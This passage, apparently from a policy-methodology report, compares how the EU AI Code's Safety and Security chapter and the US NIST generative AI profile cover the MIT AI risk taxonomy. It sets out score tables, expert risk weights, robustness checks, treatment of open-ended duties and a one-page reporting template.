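Depending on how one makes these judgment calls, the EU chapter mentions 16 to 20 entries and the US profile 17 to 20.

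### Nine pairs of scores

| What counts | How entries count | EU chapter | US profile | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 24 equal entries | 17 (71%) | 18 (75%) | US, by one entry |
| Any mention | Weapons entry split, 28 entries | 20 (71%) | 21 (75%) | US, by one entry |
| Any mention | Expert weights | 67–82% | 71–83% | Undecided |
| Specified measures | 24 equal entries | 8 (33%) | 16 (67%) | US |
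| Specified measures | Weapons entry split, 28 entries | 11 (39%) | 19 (68%) | US |
| Specified measures | Expert weights | 28–46% | 60–76% | US |
| Binding duty | 24 equal entries | 6 (25%) | 0 | EU |
| Binding duty | Weapons entry split, 28 entries | 9 (32%) | 0 | EU |
| Binding duty | Expert weights | 22–37% | 0% | EU |

The US profile scores higher than the EU chapter whenever specified measures are enough for a tick. This result is fairly robust, since the US profile would still lead by 13 to 9 if the coder had been too generous to it on three entries and too strict with the EU chapter on one. If a tick requires a binding duty, the EU chapter scores higher regardless of the weights.

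The two instruments are too close to rank on mentions alone. A coder who read "non-human welfare" as including AI would score them as tied, and one who also read "economic security" as covering jobs would put the EU chapter ahead.

Splitting the entry on cyberattacks and weapons into five, as in the earlier example, changes none of the rankings. Both documents cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not autonomous weapons, so each gains three covered entries.

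The weights are experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from each risk with pragmatic mitigations in place, taken from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's text gives the estimate for seven of the risks and puts the others between 5% and 10%. A full study would take exact weights from the panel's public data, but this range is enough to show which rankings don't depend on the exact values. The comparison omits AI welfare because it did not fit the survey.

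The EU chapter mentions five of the seven risks with known weights, which add up to 56. The two it omits add up to 18. It also mentions 12 of the 16 risks with unknown weights. Its lowest possible score assumes 5 for each of those 12 and 10 for each of the other four:

**(56 + 60) ÷ (56 + 60 + 18 + 40) = 116 ÷ 174 = 67%**

Reversing the assumption gives 82%. The two documents' ranges overlap, but to compare the documents we only need the entries that one mentions and the other doesn't. Only the EU chapter mentions concentration of power (11), AI pursuing its own goals (9) and multi-agent risks (5 to 10), totaling 25 to 30. Only the US profile mentions inequality and worse jobs (11), unequal performance, the loss of a shared reality and the devaluation of human effort (5 to 10 each for the last three), totaling 26 to 41. The US profile has the higher total under most possible weights, but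 not all.

The largest disagreement, which the table doesn't show, is over the US profile. Slattery and colleagues credit it with 10 of the 24 taxonomy entries (42%), while the count here is 18 (75%). They put each of the profile's listed risks under one entry and don't count its suggested actions, whereas the coder for this report read the whole text. Both counts use the same document and taxonomy, so the difference comes from the coding rule alone.

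### One tick for a sentence, one for a procedure

Both documents get credit for measures against weapons, but those measures involve very different amounts of work. The main US action is a single sentence. Under it, organisations should prepare a test plan and response policy before developing highly capable models, so that they can check periodically for dangerous CBRN or cyber capabilities. Other actions add a plan for halting development and tests of whether users can bypass the safeguards.

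A company that follows the EU chapter has to:

1. write scenarios of how its model could contribute to an attack;
2. test the model at least as hard as a relevant attacker would, normally with outside evaluators as well;
3. estimate how likely and how severe the harm is;
4. define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached;
5. decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error;
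6. hold back, restrict or fix the model if it isn't.

The EU measures on security and incidents are just as specific. In the chapter, the attackers that companies should expect include a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

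The US profile's lead on specified measures therefore shows that it makes practical suggestions for more kinds of risk, but not that those suggestions are more thorough. At least one section is also dated. The section on CBRN weapons reports that language models gave little help beyond an ordinary search engine, but that finding was about models available before July 2024. The section gets full credit in a coverage score whether or not the finding is still true.

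### When the remit is deliberately narrow

The EU chapter gets no credit for addressing unequal performance across groups, but it was not meant to cover hiring tools that work badly for some applicants. According to its recitals, it applies only to models with systemic risk, and other EU laws complement it.

As with the invented hiring law, we could count only the entries within the remit. Suppose we choose five: disinformation at scale, cyberattacks and weapons, AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, and attacks on AI systems. The EU chapter has specified measures for all five and the US profile for four, so the order reverses.

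But this choice of entries follows the EU chapter's own list of risks, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. An independent panel might well have included concentration of power, which the EU chapter only mentions.

The US profile also has a narrow scope, though this is harder to notice because it lists twelve risks. NIST included only risks that already had empirical evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative" risks from more advanced systems, which probably explains the zero for AI pursuing its own goals. That rule was reasonable for a guide to the products of the time, but a government that copied the profile today would leave out the same risks.

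The result can also depend on which parts of a document are counted. The EU Code has separate chapters on transparency and copyright. The US profile gets its tick for the devaluation of human effort mainly for its actions on intellectual property. Counting the EU copyright chapter would probably earn the EU the same tick and raise its mentions from 17 to 18, level with the US profile.

For a narrow instrument, it's best to report two coverage figures, one for the entries an independent panel assigned to it and one for the full taxonomy. The researcher should also name the instrument responsible for each entry outside the remit. If nobody can name one, the gap is in the portfolio of instruments, not in the scored document.

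### When the drafters tell companies to keep looking

Seven of the EU chapter's nine bare mentions come from one sentence in Appendix 1.1, which lists examples such as privacy, the environment, concentration of power and hateful content. Three of those seven entries also appear elsewhere in the chapter, so removing the sentence would reduce the number of entries mentioned from 17 to 13.

Companies must draw on the examples in this sentence when they list the risks their model could pose, so it affects what they assess, even though it looks like the paragraph that a drafter could add to inflate a score. They must also consider past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Those that are go through nearly the same process as the four compulsory ones.

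The duty is therefore conditional, and a coder has to decide how to score it. If the coder gave full credit for the seven risks in that sentence, the EU chapter's score for specified measures would rise from 8 to 15, one point below the US profile's 16, and its score for binding duties would rise from 6 to 13.

Partial credit is appropriate. A company that found a serious systemic privacy risk couldn't simply ignore it. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company could therefore decide that discrimination doesn't qualify because its model discriminates no more than older ones do. Even if a risk qualifies, the company has more freedom than with the four compulsory risks, because it can use criteria other than measurable tiers if tiers don't suit that risk.

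The US profile has open-ended actions as well. It suggests that organisations set up processes to identify emergent risks, consult outsiders, and run exercises to find unforeseen failures. These actions apply to more organisations than the EU duty does, but they are voluntary.

A coverage score counts only the risks that the taxonomy lists. Before the MIT list had an entry for collusion between AI agents, a duty to search for new dangers could have led a company to discover that its own agents were colluding, yet the instrument would have scored the same without that duty. The more a policy relies on finding new risks, the more the score understates its value.

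Researchers should report an open-ended duty on its own line, outside the total. The line should state who has to search, how often, what counts as a finding and what must happen next. Under the EU chapter, the company must search at least before a model goes on the market, and again when something undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

The duty also produces evidence of its effect, because companies must describe their search for risks in a report to the AI Office and publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If 20 companies filed reports and every one listed only the four compulsory risks, the open-ended duty would probably be having little effect. If several had added a fifth risk and changed their models because of it, that would be better evidence that the duty works than any taxonomy coverage score.

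### A reporting template

The adviser's sentence needs rewriting. One version the codes support is "the US profile specifies measures for 16 of the 24 MIT entries and the EU chapter for 8, but the US measures are all voluntary". The codes don't support the recommendation, because the comparison doesn't show which document makes AI systems safer. The template below should fit on one page, and its last column is filled in for this comparison.

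| Item | What to report | This comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, worded no more strongly than the evidence allows | The US profile specifies measures for more MIT entries; only the EU measures carry out binding duties |
| Taxonomy | Name, version, level and number of entries; any entries merged, split or excluded, with reasons | MIT Domain Taxonomy, March 2026, 24 subdomains; recount with the weapons entry split into five |
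| Relevance | Who decided which entries fit the instruments' purpose, and when | No panel; all 24 entries counted |
| Documents | Full titles, versions and parts scored; legal status; cutoff date | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter only, July 2025; NIST AI 600-1, July 2024; status at 15 August 2026 |
| Coding rule | What earns each code, whether one passage can count twice, and the provision behind each code | Four levels; closest entry only; provisions in the coding table |
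| Agreement | Number of coders and their agreement on each entry, before discussion | One coder; agreement unknown |
| Weights | Source, what they measure, and what is missing | Equal; then experts' chance of catastrophe with mitigations, with limits for 16 entries and AI welfare excluded |
| Range of scores | The simple count first, then every planned recount and the difference between the documents | Mentions: EU 67–82%, US 71–83%. Measures: EU 28–46%, US 60–76%. Duties: EU 22–37%, US 0% |
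| Stability | Which rankings hold in every version and which reverse | US leads on measures, EU on duties; mentions too close to rank |
| Open-ended duties | Who must look for unlisted risks, and what follows if they find one | EU: binding, but only for systemic risks. US: suggested |
| Not assessed | Everything a reader might wrongly assume the score includes | Other EU and US law, including state laws that may refer to the profile; compliance; enforcement; quality of the measures; effect on harm |
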